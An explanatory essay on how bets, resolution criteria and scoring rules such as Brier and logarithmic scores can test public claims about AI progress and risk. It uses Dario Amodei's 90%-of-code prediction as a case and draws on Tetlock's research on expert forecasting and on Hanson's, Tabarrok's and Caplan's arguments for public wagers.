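# Bets, scored forecasts and the testing of public claims about AI progress and risk

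## What makes a public claim testable

Company heads, researchers and critics often make public claims about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve and what damage it could do. Many of these claims have no date or measure, or a date so distant that nobody will remember to check. Bets and scored forecasts are a partial remedy. In a bet, people who disagree stake money on an outcome. In a scored forecast, a person states a probability and someone later grades it against what happened. Supporters think these commitments expose empty talk and show whose views on AI deserve trust. Critics reply that someone can lose a bet and still be right about the larger question. The two camps disagree most sharply about predictions of catastrophe. Bets and scored forecasts both require a claim that someone can check.

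### From a remark to a question

At an event in Washington on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he thought the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The prediction is good by the standards of public claims about AI because it has a number and a deadline, but it is still too vague to settle.

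It was unclear whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean "all the code produced". The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, chose the charitable reading, that he meant only Anthropic's code. The result depends almost entirely on which reading is used. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company's share at 70% to 90% in January 2026. Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub.

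A testable claim also needs to specify what it counts. A little over seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote around half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. If the count includes all useful code, even scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the estimate is closer to 90%. These figures rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders cannot check them. Line counts are also easy to inflate, because a short program can print thousands of lines. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to writing forecasting questions, lists such "trivial pathways" among the common problems with questions.

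A source has to report the number precisely enough to compare it with the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026. That is the company's own count, and it doesn't settle whether the share reached 90%. The wording of the question must also make clear whether it is about the true share or the share Anthropic announces. The *Question Approval Checklist* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, treats a question as being about the true answer unless the question's writer stresses otherwise. If questions were about announced figures instead, a company could settle a question about itself by issuing a press release.

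The last requirement is a judge. Amodei said in October 2025 that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added "on many teams". Redwood Research judged it probably false even for Anthropic. When reporters at The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot about the prediction, the chatbot gave it an F. A year after the speech, *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology commentator's column on Daring Fireball, concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly oversimplified. These judges disagreed partly about the facts and partly about the question, which nobody had fixed in advance.

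A version that two opponents could sign might run as follows:

> Will AI have written at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic staff merged into the company's codebase between 11 August and 10 September 2025? The answer will come from a report, published by Anthropic by 31 December 2025, that gives the figure and explains how it was counted. Code that AI generates as training data does not count. A named arbiter whom both sides accept will decide any doubtful case and cancel the question if Anthropic publishes no such figure.

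Resolution criteria are the written rules that fix the source, date and threshold used to decide a bet or forecast question. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* recommends deciding what event counts and naming the document that would prove it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also call for fallback sources and provisions for edge cases, and say the site normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. They recommend forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it yes or no without asking what it meant. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" has trouble passing because there is no agreed way to tell such a goal from one that humans supplied. When a theme is too broad for a single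 question, Metaculus suggests writing several narrow ones.

A claim that looks plain can turn out to be ambiguous years later. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet went to an arbiter.

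Redwood Research doubted that the share of code written by AI was a good measure of automation, and guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive. A precise question about merged lines can therefore have a clear answer without settling how much of a programmer's work AI could take over, which is what most listeners cared about.

### Why one miss rarely refutes a forecast

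The idea that a serious claim must be open to refutation owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the contrast between Einstein's theory and psychoanalysis that impressed him as a young man. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which physicists of the time thought highly improbable, and Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis. He also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", which supports writing resolution criteria before the result is known.

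Some well-known statements about AI have almost no testable content by this standard. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "We are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people, but gave no measure for it (Fortune, 2026). He had earlier written in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots" able to do real-world tasks, and a year without such robots would be consistent with "may". Amodei likewise said in March 2025 that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. A photo caption in Fore's article left out the "may", which turned a possibility into a prediction he had not made.

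Popper recognised that an observation that seems to contradict a theory may be a measurement error, so scientists must decide whether to accept it. He compared that decision to a jury's verdict. His critic Imre Lakatos pointed to the discovery of Neptune, which nineteenth-century astronomers predicted by applying Newton's laws to irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Had they found no planet, Lakatos argued, they would have kept Newton's laws and blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by a certain date could make a similar defence if the date passes without it, saying that the technology arrived on time but companies were slow to adopt it. That may be true, so it helps to have the person say beforehand how much a missed deadline would count against their view.

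A theory that says an event must happen is false if the event doesn't happen, but a theory that says only that the event is likely could still be true. Sober's *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* illustrates this with a pack of cards. A fair draw from a normal pack has only a 1 in 52 chance of yielding the seven of hearts, yet drawing that card gives no reason to think that somebody rigged the pack. An improbable result can even support the hypothesis that made it improbable. Suppose that an urn contains either 2% white balls or 0.0001%, and you draw a white one. The draw was unlikely on the 2% hypothesis, but it favours that hypothesis by 20,000 to 1.

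Sober concludes that evidence of this kind always compares rivals. Under the Law of Likelihood, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first than under the second. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objects that the criterion of testability Sober built on this idea puts too weak a limit on the auxiliary assumptions a claim may use. To address this problem in public forecasting, each side should publish its numerical forecast before the event, so that it cannot choose convenient assumptions afterwards.

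In place of refutation, one can then score a person over many forecasts or compare how well rival views predicted the same event.

### Odds and scores

Bettors often state odds rather than probabilities. The implied probability is the one at which a bet would break even on average. It equals the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the possible winnings, so staking $1 to win $4 implies 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Someone who accepts those terms in the hope of profit presumably thinks the event is at least 20% likely, but their estimate could be 25% or 90%.

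Two people who disagree about an event's probability can usually find odds that both consider favourable. Suppose a believer gives the event a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 2%. They settle on odds that imply 10%, so the believer stakes $1 to win $9. The believer expects to gain 0.20 × $9 − 0.80 × $1 = $1.00 on average, and the sceptic expects to gain 0.98 × $1 − 0.02 × $9 = $0.80.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of 50 events is well calibrated at that level if 35 of them happen, and overconfident if only 25 do. Ten questions are too few to distinguish a forecaster who was right to say 70% from one who should have said 60%, because if ten independent events each have a true chance of 60%, seven or more will happen about 38% of the time.

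A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score penalizes such uninformative forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Forecasting 50% on every question scores exactly 0.25.

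The score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, she can expect 0.30, which is worse. Brier tried the method on ten actual rain forecasts. He added the errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and halving his figures gives the version used here. On that version, the rain forecaster scored about 0.095, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

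### What a failed long shot teaches

Comparing two views on a single event requires the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one view than under the other. We can compare the earlier believer at 20% and sceptic at 2% this way.

If the event happens, the ratio is 0.20/0.02, so the evidence favours the believer by 10 to 1. An onlooker who had thought the two views equally plausible should now give the believer's view a probability of about 91%.

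The believer gave the event an 80% chance of not happening, and the sceptic gave it 98%. If it does not happen, the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.98/0.80). The same onlooker should lower their probability for the believer's view from 50% to about 45%. It would take about a dozen independent misses of this kind to outweigh one hit.

We therefore learn little when a long shot fails. Both the believer and the sceptic expect the sceptic to win such a bet most of the time, so each win is only weak evidence that he was right. This affects whether anyone can falsify claims of AI catastrophe, because many of the most alarming predictions are long shots over any short period. The believer also cannot make many low-probability predictions and count only the one that succeeds. To combine the evidence from independent events, one multiplies the likelihood ratios for all of them,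 including the failures.

A question can be a good one to bet on if either outcome would be informative about whose forecast was better. For example, if one side gives an event an 80% chance and the other gives it 30%, the event happening favours the higher forecast by about 2.7 to 1, and the event not happening favours the lower one by 3.5 to 1.

Redwood Research applied this reasoning to Amodei's "three to six months", which it read as a probability of around 65% within six months. It claimed "a little over 1 bit" of credit for having doubted him. One bit means having given twice the probability to what happened. For example, a critic who had given the event 25% would have put 75% on a miss, compared with 35% for Amodei on this reading. That ratio is 2.1 to 1, or just over one bit. It seems about right to count the miss moderately against Amodei's judgement of timing. But the 65% is Redwood's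 reconstruction, and Redwood also had to guess what full probabilities it would have stated at the time.

### Four instruments

The tools for holding people to their claims differ in who takes part and in what gets a score.

| Instrument | Who takes part | What is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person bet | Two people who disagree and agree on terms | One outcome, at agreed odds |
| Prediction market | Any number of traders | Each trader's profit or loss |
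| Forecasting tournament | Many forecasters who answer the same questions | Each person's probabilities, averaged over all questions |
| Public scorecard | A grader, and speakers who may never have agreed to take part | Past statements, often without probabilities |

A bet ties a named person to a claim, but it yields only one result and a rough bound on what each party believed. In a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 20 cents, the implied probability is 20%. That price summarizes many people's trades and does not tie any particular executive to a public claim. Tournaments produce the long records needed for calibration and Brier scores, but the people who make the boldest public claims about AI do not have to enter.

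Scorecards do reach those people, because nobody has to consent to being graded. The writer of Daring Fireball marked Amodei's claim in a calendar and came back a year later. The drawback is that the grader often chooses the terms after the result is in. In one public list of graded predictions for 2025, the grader marked Dario Amodei's "False in the relevant sense", on the ground that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Someone replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code, and probably what Amodei had meant. Grading can also discourage people from making specific predictions. Redwood Research worried that its own verdict would have this effect on company heads, and promised to praise those who made meaningful short-term predictions.

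## How experts respond when their predictions fail

The best-known evidence on how experts handle failed predictions comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania. He began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He measured how accurate the experts were and how far they changed their minds when events went against them. Bets and scores can work as their supporters hope only if people learn from the results rather than explain away every loss.

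### Two decades of forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They included journalists, foreign policy specialists, economists and intelligence analysts, according to a passage the blogger ayjay (2010) reproduced. Over about two decades, Tetlock asked them questions such as whether apartheid would end peacefully in South Africa, whether Quebec would secede from Canada and whether the dot-com bubble would burst. According to Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment*, the typical participant had a doctorate, and participants had an average of 12 years of experience.

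Each question offered three possible outcomes. For example, a country's economic growth might fall below 1.75%, land between 1.75% and 3.25%, or exceed 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three, so a split of 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Most questions concerned outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

Accounts of Tetlock's book disagree about how much data it contains. Some give about 28,000 predictions, but the passage on ayjay's blog gives 82,361. Most of the difference arises because experts gave three probabilities for each question, one per possible outcome, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. The smaller count is the better guide to how much evidence Tetlock had, because the three probabilities had to add up to 100%, so any two determine the third.

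Tetlock compared the experts with a chimpanzee throwing darts, represented by a forecast that gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third. Collins reports that the experts barely beat it. Confident people can lose to the chimpanzee even if they are right most of the time. If an expert always puts 80% on one outcome and 10% on each of the others, her Brier score, averaged over the three outcomes, is 0.02 when she picks the right outcome and about 0.49 when she doesn't. The chimpanzee scores 0.22 every time, so she has to be right about 57% of the time to match it.

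Tetlock also compared the experts with simple statistical rules, such as one that predicts that change will continue at its past rate. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the average forecaster matched or beat some of these rules but did much worse than those based on fuller statistical analysis. One reason was that forecasters overestimated the probability that the status quo would change. Specialists did about as well as "dilettantes", Tetlock's name for professionals forecasting outside their own field. Both groups did better than undergraduates.

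In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock called overconfidence the book's major finding. When experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. A person who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time can expect a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time.

Politicians and reviewers have since made the findings sound worse than they were. Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt the many experts on the other side. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, reject the popular summary that experts did no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. They also scored some decades-old forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked groups of 13 and 34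 people, respectively, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. When they put the chance above 50%, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and the others 45%.

Specialists had no advantage on a parallel set of questions about secession and border changes (0.097 against 0.092), so expertise helped on one subject but not another. Tetlock and colleagues warn against concluding much more, because the samples were small and they had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

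### Hedgehogs and foxes

In the book, good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking, and little in their years of experience. Tetlock described the styles with a line from the Greek poet Archilochus: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply one large idea to every subject and distrust complications. Foxes borrow from several theories, criticize their own reasoning and see the case for outcomes they don't expect. Most people fall somewhere between the two.

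Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. Forecasters' politics mattered less than whether they were foxes or hedgehogs. A hedgehog could be a socialist, a libertarian, or someone sure that environmental collapse was close, and people with moderate views did better than extremists of any camp. *Predicting progress*, which studied a three-year tournament with 520 participants on trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels, likewise found that political ideology was of limited use in identifying accurate forecasters.

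Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their own specialities, where one would expect knowledge to help most. LeCompte attributes this to their extrapolating too far from a rigid view, and to extra knowledge making them less flexible. They were also more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, and their boldest predictions tended to be wrong more often than right. Even the foxes were far less accurate than the statistical models.

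Journalists tend to prefer hedgehogs. Tetlock gives the example of a television producer choosing between a guest who is sure that fundamentalists will stage a coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years and one who explains why the country could be unstable but will probably stay as it is. The producer will pick the first. In the book, the experts with the most media exposure also tended to be the most overconfident, though this was a correlation and the fame may have come first. The public therefore hears disproportionately from people whose forecasts deserve less trust.

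The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in a 2011 debate with Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*. One argument in their favour is that they sometimes foresee what nobody else does. The Long Now Foundation (2007) credited hedgehogs with predicting the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. The same people also wrongly predicted a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable bonus made up for those that failed. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions didn't close the gap either.

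Open-mindedness can also distort people's probability estimates. When Tetlock asked people to imagine detailed scenarios, they came to see those scenarios as more likely, and the probabilities they gave to competing outcomes could add up to well over 100%. Foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were more prone to this than hedgehogs. There was some evidence that the exercise made their forecasts less accurate.

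### How far beliefs moved

A forecaster can be inaccurate and still learn from the results. To see whether experts did, Tetlock asked them, before the outcome was known, how confident they were in their own theory of the situation, how likely an outcome was if that theory was right, and how likely it was if the main rival theory was right. He called these reputational bets. Once the outcome was known, he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should change their mind, given their own estimates, and compare that with the change they reported.

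In a hypothetical case, a specialist in the late 1980s is 80% confident that the Soviet system is stable. She gives the Communist Party a 90% chance of still being in power in five years if she is right, and a 30% chance if the system is fragile, as a rival theory holds. The party then loses power within the five years.

She gave that result a 10% chance on her own theory and a 70% chance on the rival one, so the likelihood ratio is 7 to 1 against her theory. She began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of her theory (80% against 20%). Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 7, so by her own estimates her confidence should drop from 80% to about 36%. Had the party stayed in power, the same method would have raised it to 92%.

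The experts did not move that far. LeCompte reports that when events went against them, foxes made 59% of the change that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs made 19%. When events went their way, foxes made 60% of it and hedgehogs made 80%. Applied to the Soviet example, these averages give the following results:

| Confidence in her theory, starting from 80% | Bayes' rule | A typical fox | A typical hedgehog |
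|---|---|---|---|
| After the party falls | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| After the party survives | 92% | 87% | 90% |

Some hedgehogs went in the wrong direction and became more confident after a failure.

Hedgehogs accepted most of the credit when their predictions succeeded but little of the blame when they failed. Doubts about the test don't explain this difference, because they are as much a reason to distrust a success as a failure. Some doubt was perhaps sensible, since the experts gave their probabilities quickly and two theories may not cover all the possibilities. But that fits the foxes, who discounted good and bad news by almost the same amount.

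If an expert starts out 50% confident in her theory, and then has one success and one failure, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, the two should cancel out and leave her at 50%. Reacting as the average fox did would leave her at about 49%. The average hedgehog's reactions would take her to about 65%, making her more confident in her theory even though her record is no better than even.

Part of the trouble lay in the original forecasts. The specialist in the example should have given the party a 78% chance of surviving, which is the average of the 90% from her own theory and the 30% from the rival theory, weighted by her confidence in each. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, unprompted experts almost always calculated the odds as if their own theory were certainly correct.

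Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. They remembered other people's forecasts as less accurate than they were. A person who remembers being right sees no reason to change, but a dated written forecast at least prevents this error of memory.

### Seven defences

Most of the experts whose predictions failed kept their theories without denying the facts, and gave reasons why the failure should not count. Tetlock calls these reasons belief-system defences, and LeCompte lists seven from Tetlock's book. The table applies them to an imaginary forecaster who said in 1992 that Quebec had an 80% chance of leaving Canada within five years if the federal government refused to give it more power. Quebec's separatists lost a referendum in 1995 by about one percentage point.

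| Defence | What the forecaster could say |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | The government did offer Quebec more power, so nobody has tested my forecast. |
| An outside shock | An economic scare that had nothing to do with my theory frightened voters into staying. |
| Almost right | A swing of less than one point would have broken up the country. |
| Off on timing | Quebec will still leave, but it will take another ten years. |
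| Politics is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast events like these, so you shouldn't judge my theory by them. |
| The right mistake | Preparing for a break-up that never came was better than ignoring a real one. |
| Bad luck | I left a 20% chance that Quebec would stay, and that is what happened. |

Some of these defences are easier to check than others. The bad-luck defence is plausible for one forecast but less so as misses accumulate. If ten independent forecasts each have an 80% chance of being right, five or more will fail only about 3% of the time. The timing defence is harder to check, because a forecast with no new deadline can never fail. The claim that politics is unpredictable undermines the forecaster's own position, because anyone who believed it in 1992 should not have said 80%.

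Tetlock had examined the "almost right" defence in a 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly took a different course. For Study 2, he went back to experts who had made conditional forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, and asked them about ways events could have turned out differently. Someone who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union, for example, could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which collapsed within three days, had nearly succeeded.

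He also measured the experts' cognitive style, combining their need for closure (a liking for firm answers and a discomfort with ambiguity) with their preference for simple explanations. High scorers resembled those he later called hedgehogs.

The experts, especially the high scorers, were readier to believe in a close call when it protected their forecast from refutation. In Study 1 of the same paper, which covered events further in the past, the experts instead rejected close calls that would have undermined their preferred account of history, and again the high scorers did so most. The paper's subtitle, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", summarizes this attitude.

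The contrast between the studies is more informative than either study alone. Study 2 could partly reflect real knowledge, since the experts may have known how close the Soviet coup came to succeeding. But people who believed that small accidents often change the course of history should have accepted the inconvenient close calls too. Because Tetlock could not assign people a cognitive style, his data show that rigid thinkers used the defence more, but they don't prove that rigidity was the cause.

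### When a defence is sound

Tetlock doesn't regard all these defences as excuses. History happens only once, and a good forecaster can be unlucky. A conditional forecast also goes untested if its condition is never met. He ended the 1998 paper by noting that one observer may see a willingness to entertain close calls as a face-saving trick, while another sees it as a proper respect for chance.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tried to allow for experts' defences by rescoring their forecasts. He gave partial credit for near misses, which helped hedgehogs more than foxes because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse. But the two groups' scores became equal only when the credit was implausibly generous. He also allowed for cases in which experts disputed whether their forecasts had failed. This didn't help the hedgehogs catch up, because both groups raised such disputes about equally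 often.

Tetlock and colleagues did the same for the 25-year forecasts. In 2022 they asked which alternative histories since 1997 were at least moderately plausible. On the nuclear questions they found only one, an Iran with nuclear weapons. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had been a nuclear power since 2008, the specialists' lead over other forecasters grew from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On the border questions, they rescored the forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had broken away, one at a time. This made everybody's score slightly worse and left specialists without a significant advantage or disadvantage. The comparison between groups therefore changed little, although the judgements about which alternatives were plausible were informal.

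The result was different for nuclear war. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave an average 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists got the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If there had been a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. The ranking depends entirely on whether that one event happened. A pessimist who says the world was lucky may be making an excuse, but the scores can't prove that he is.

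Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring instead for forecasts of disasters. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose a war breaks out after one person put the chance at 10% and another at 1%. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic penalties are 2.3 and 4.6, so the person who nearly ruled out the war is penalized twice as heavily. This gives forecasters a strong reason not to round small dangers down to zero. Under either rule, though, everyone usually scores well on an unlikely event, because it usually doesn't happen.

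A reasonable test of a defence is whether the person using it would accept it from an opponent. Tetlock found that experts often wouldn't, and LeCompte says this one-sidedness makes the near-miss defence look weak. One can also ask forecasters to name in advance the shocks or failed conditions that would excuse them. The Quebec forecaster would be more convincing if he had said in 1992 what kind of government offer would cancel his prediction.

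Researchers who study forecasting have the same problem. Tetlock and colleagues describe a dispute between Radical Skeptics, who consider long-range political forecasting futile, and Meliorists, who think skill is possible on some subjects. Skeptics can attribute experts' successes to luck or easy questions, and Meliorists can blame failures on the choice of subject, small samples or poor training. Neither camp has said how good or bad the results would have to be to change its mind. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that both positions are unfalsifiable as they stand, and propose that the two sides design studies together and state beforehand how much each possible result should change their views. Tetlock has since helped to run such an adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

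### Whether keeping score changes people

Tetlock's book describes what experts did when a researcher recorded their forecasts, but it doesn't say whether regular scoring would have made them better forecasters. In 2011 the US intelligence community began sponsoring much larger tournaments, and Tetlock's group used them to run experiments.

Forecasting tournaments gave fairly good evidence that people can learn to forecast more accurately. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module over four years of tournaments. The module took less than an hour and taught people to avoid common errors in judging probabilities. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of a control group. For a forecaster who would otherwise have scored 0.20, that means about 0.18 or 0.19. The gain is useful for an hour's work but small compared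 with the errors Tetlock had found in experts. Because the control group also forecast in the tournaments, the difference measures the effect of training, not of being scored.

Mellers and her co-authors (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to conditions that tested training, teamwork, and tracking (grouping the most accurate people together). *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Past accuracy predicted later accuracy, so the best results were not just luck. Superforecasters are chosen on this basis, from the people with top records in earlier tournaments. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the new data, unlike his earlier work, showed it was possible to both spot and cultivate talent. But the participants had chosen to take part, and they were more intelligent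 and knew more about politics than the general population.

Tetlock thought forecasting tournaments might make people more moderate, because they force people to turn slogans into probabilities. The abstract of his study with Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, which Marginal Revolution (2018) reprinted, gives the example of some people saying that Donald Trump will start a ruinous trade war and others saying that he will save American factory workers. If asked for numbers, one side might put the chance of a trade war at 60% and the other at 35%. They still disagree, but each has admitted that the other could be right, and both will later see how their forecasts scored.

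In *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes compared people who actively forecast US domestic events during a two-year tournament with people who did not. The forecasters had less polarized views on policy and described their own politics as more moderate. There was also evidence that they saw the other side as more moderate.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that forecasting changed anyone's views. Active participation is partly a choice, and people with moderate opinions may be more willing to spend two years putting numbers on uncertain events. Harford (2018) writes only that habitual forecasters "may" improve, although the article's headline, *Why good forecasters become better people*, presents the effect as fact. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people to forecast,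 measure their views before and after, and track who drops out. The John Templeton Foundation has funded further tournaments on debates over human progress. They are meant to find out which features, such as feedback on performance or contact with opponents' views, promote open-mindedness.

A moderate answer to a survey is also different from giving up a theory. The 2019 study compared people's political attitudes, but it did not repeat the test in *Expert Political Judgment* of whether people changed their minds as much as their own earlier probability estimates implied they should. Someone could become more polite about opponents and still explain away failed forecasts.

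A tournament also cannot change people who never enter it. In the long-range study, Tetlock's experts took part under a promise of anonymity because they feared professional embarrassment, and a pundit with a large audience has more to lose. Harford notes that the public usually forgets bad forecasts, while one spectacular success can sustain a reputation for years. Gardner and Tetlock acknowledged in 2011 that it would be hard to find pundits willing to make claims clear enough to test. They still thought a tournament worth funding, because spending millions of dollars on one would be justified if it made a mistake costing trillions even slightly less likely.

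## The case for public wagers, and what past wagers settled

Tetlock's experts could easily explain away a failed forecast because they had answered anonymously and staked no money. Supporters of public wagers want people to put their names to their claims and bet money on them. Robin Hanson, Alex Tabarrok and Bryan Caplan, economists at George Mason University, have made the best-known arguments for this.

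### The arguments of Hanson, Tabarrok and Caplan

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that "academics are rewarded mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". He argued that reviewers judge papers and grant proposals by what insiders think today, and lose nothing by backing a bad idea or rejecting a good one. He proposed betting markets on most disputed scientific questions. Academics would have to back their claims with at least token bets, someone would keep statistics on how well they did, and journalists could quote the odds as the current expert consensus.

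One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His contemporaries called it impossible, and he died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. In Hanson's alternative history, Wegener offers a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, thereby claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who think the theory impossible must either let that estimate stand or bet enough money to push the odds down. As evidence accumulates, the price of Wegener's bets rises, and he or his children can sell them at a profit.

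Hanson also imagined how a market could pay for research. A foundation subsidizes betting on the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, and the odds imply a 4% chance that the mass exceeds a certain value. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. It secretly bets against the high mass, publishes its result, and sells its bets once the implied chance has fallen to 0.7%. It makes $400,000, so the experiment pays for itself without a grant committee's approval. If the laboratory can't persuade other traders, it must sell at a loss or wait years for the question to be settled.

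Hanson limited the idea to questions where enough evidence eventually makes one answer stand out, and doubted that it would work for the morality of abortion. As an example, he cited Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of weather cycles. Over six months, Corbyn had won 80% of about 25 weather bets a month against a bookmaker whose odds came from the official British forecasters. Hanson thought this had earned Corbyn a hearing. Corbyn later became a prominent denier of human-caused climate change, so his betting record on the weather was a poor guide to his judgement of the climate.

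Tabarrok's slogan comes from the 2012 US presidential election, when Nate Silver, who forecast elections for The New York Times, offered a bet to a television host who had called the race a toss-up. The newspaper's public editor disapproved. Tabarrok (2012) took Silver's side in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, arguing that people who talk without caring whether they are right will, on average, lose money to people who know more. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he added that a tax on bullshit "reduces its supply", because people who might have to bet think more carefully before they speak.

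He also proposed that a blind trust should bet part of Silver's salary at the odds in Silver's own forecast. The trust would pick a side at random and reveal it only after the election, so Silver would have no reason to skew his forecast towards either candidate. But the scheme wouldn't reward accuracy, because if his odds were wrong, the trust would be as likely to take the profitable side as the losing one.

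Caplan made betting a rule of conduct in his "Bettor's Oath", in which he promises to bet on his words when challenged, or else refine or retract them. The oath also forbids gloating, since "a betting loser has far more honor" than people who never risk being wrong. On Econlib (2013) he argued that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right. His colleague Tyler Cowen feared that such a norm would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It) that it taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

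### How a bet could improve an argument

These arguments combine several benefits, and not all of them depend on money.

Two people must agree on precise terms before they can bet. The biologist Paul Ehrlich once wrote that, if he were the betting kind, he would bet at even odds on England disappearing by 2000. The economist Julian Simon offered to take that bet, or a more realistic one on the cost of raw materials. Before signing, the two men agreed on five metals, a date and a formula for the payment.

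A stake also penalizes overclaiming. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed this use of betting in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*. One of his readers wrote that whenever someone calls something certain, he asks for odds of 10 to 1 and finds that people will only accept odds much closer to even. This is only an anecdote, but the test is easy to repeat.

A written bet leaves a dated record, which guards against the memory errors that Tetlock found in the experts he studied. The opponent also has a reason to remember the bet.

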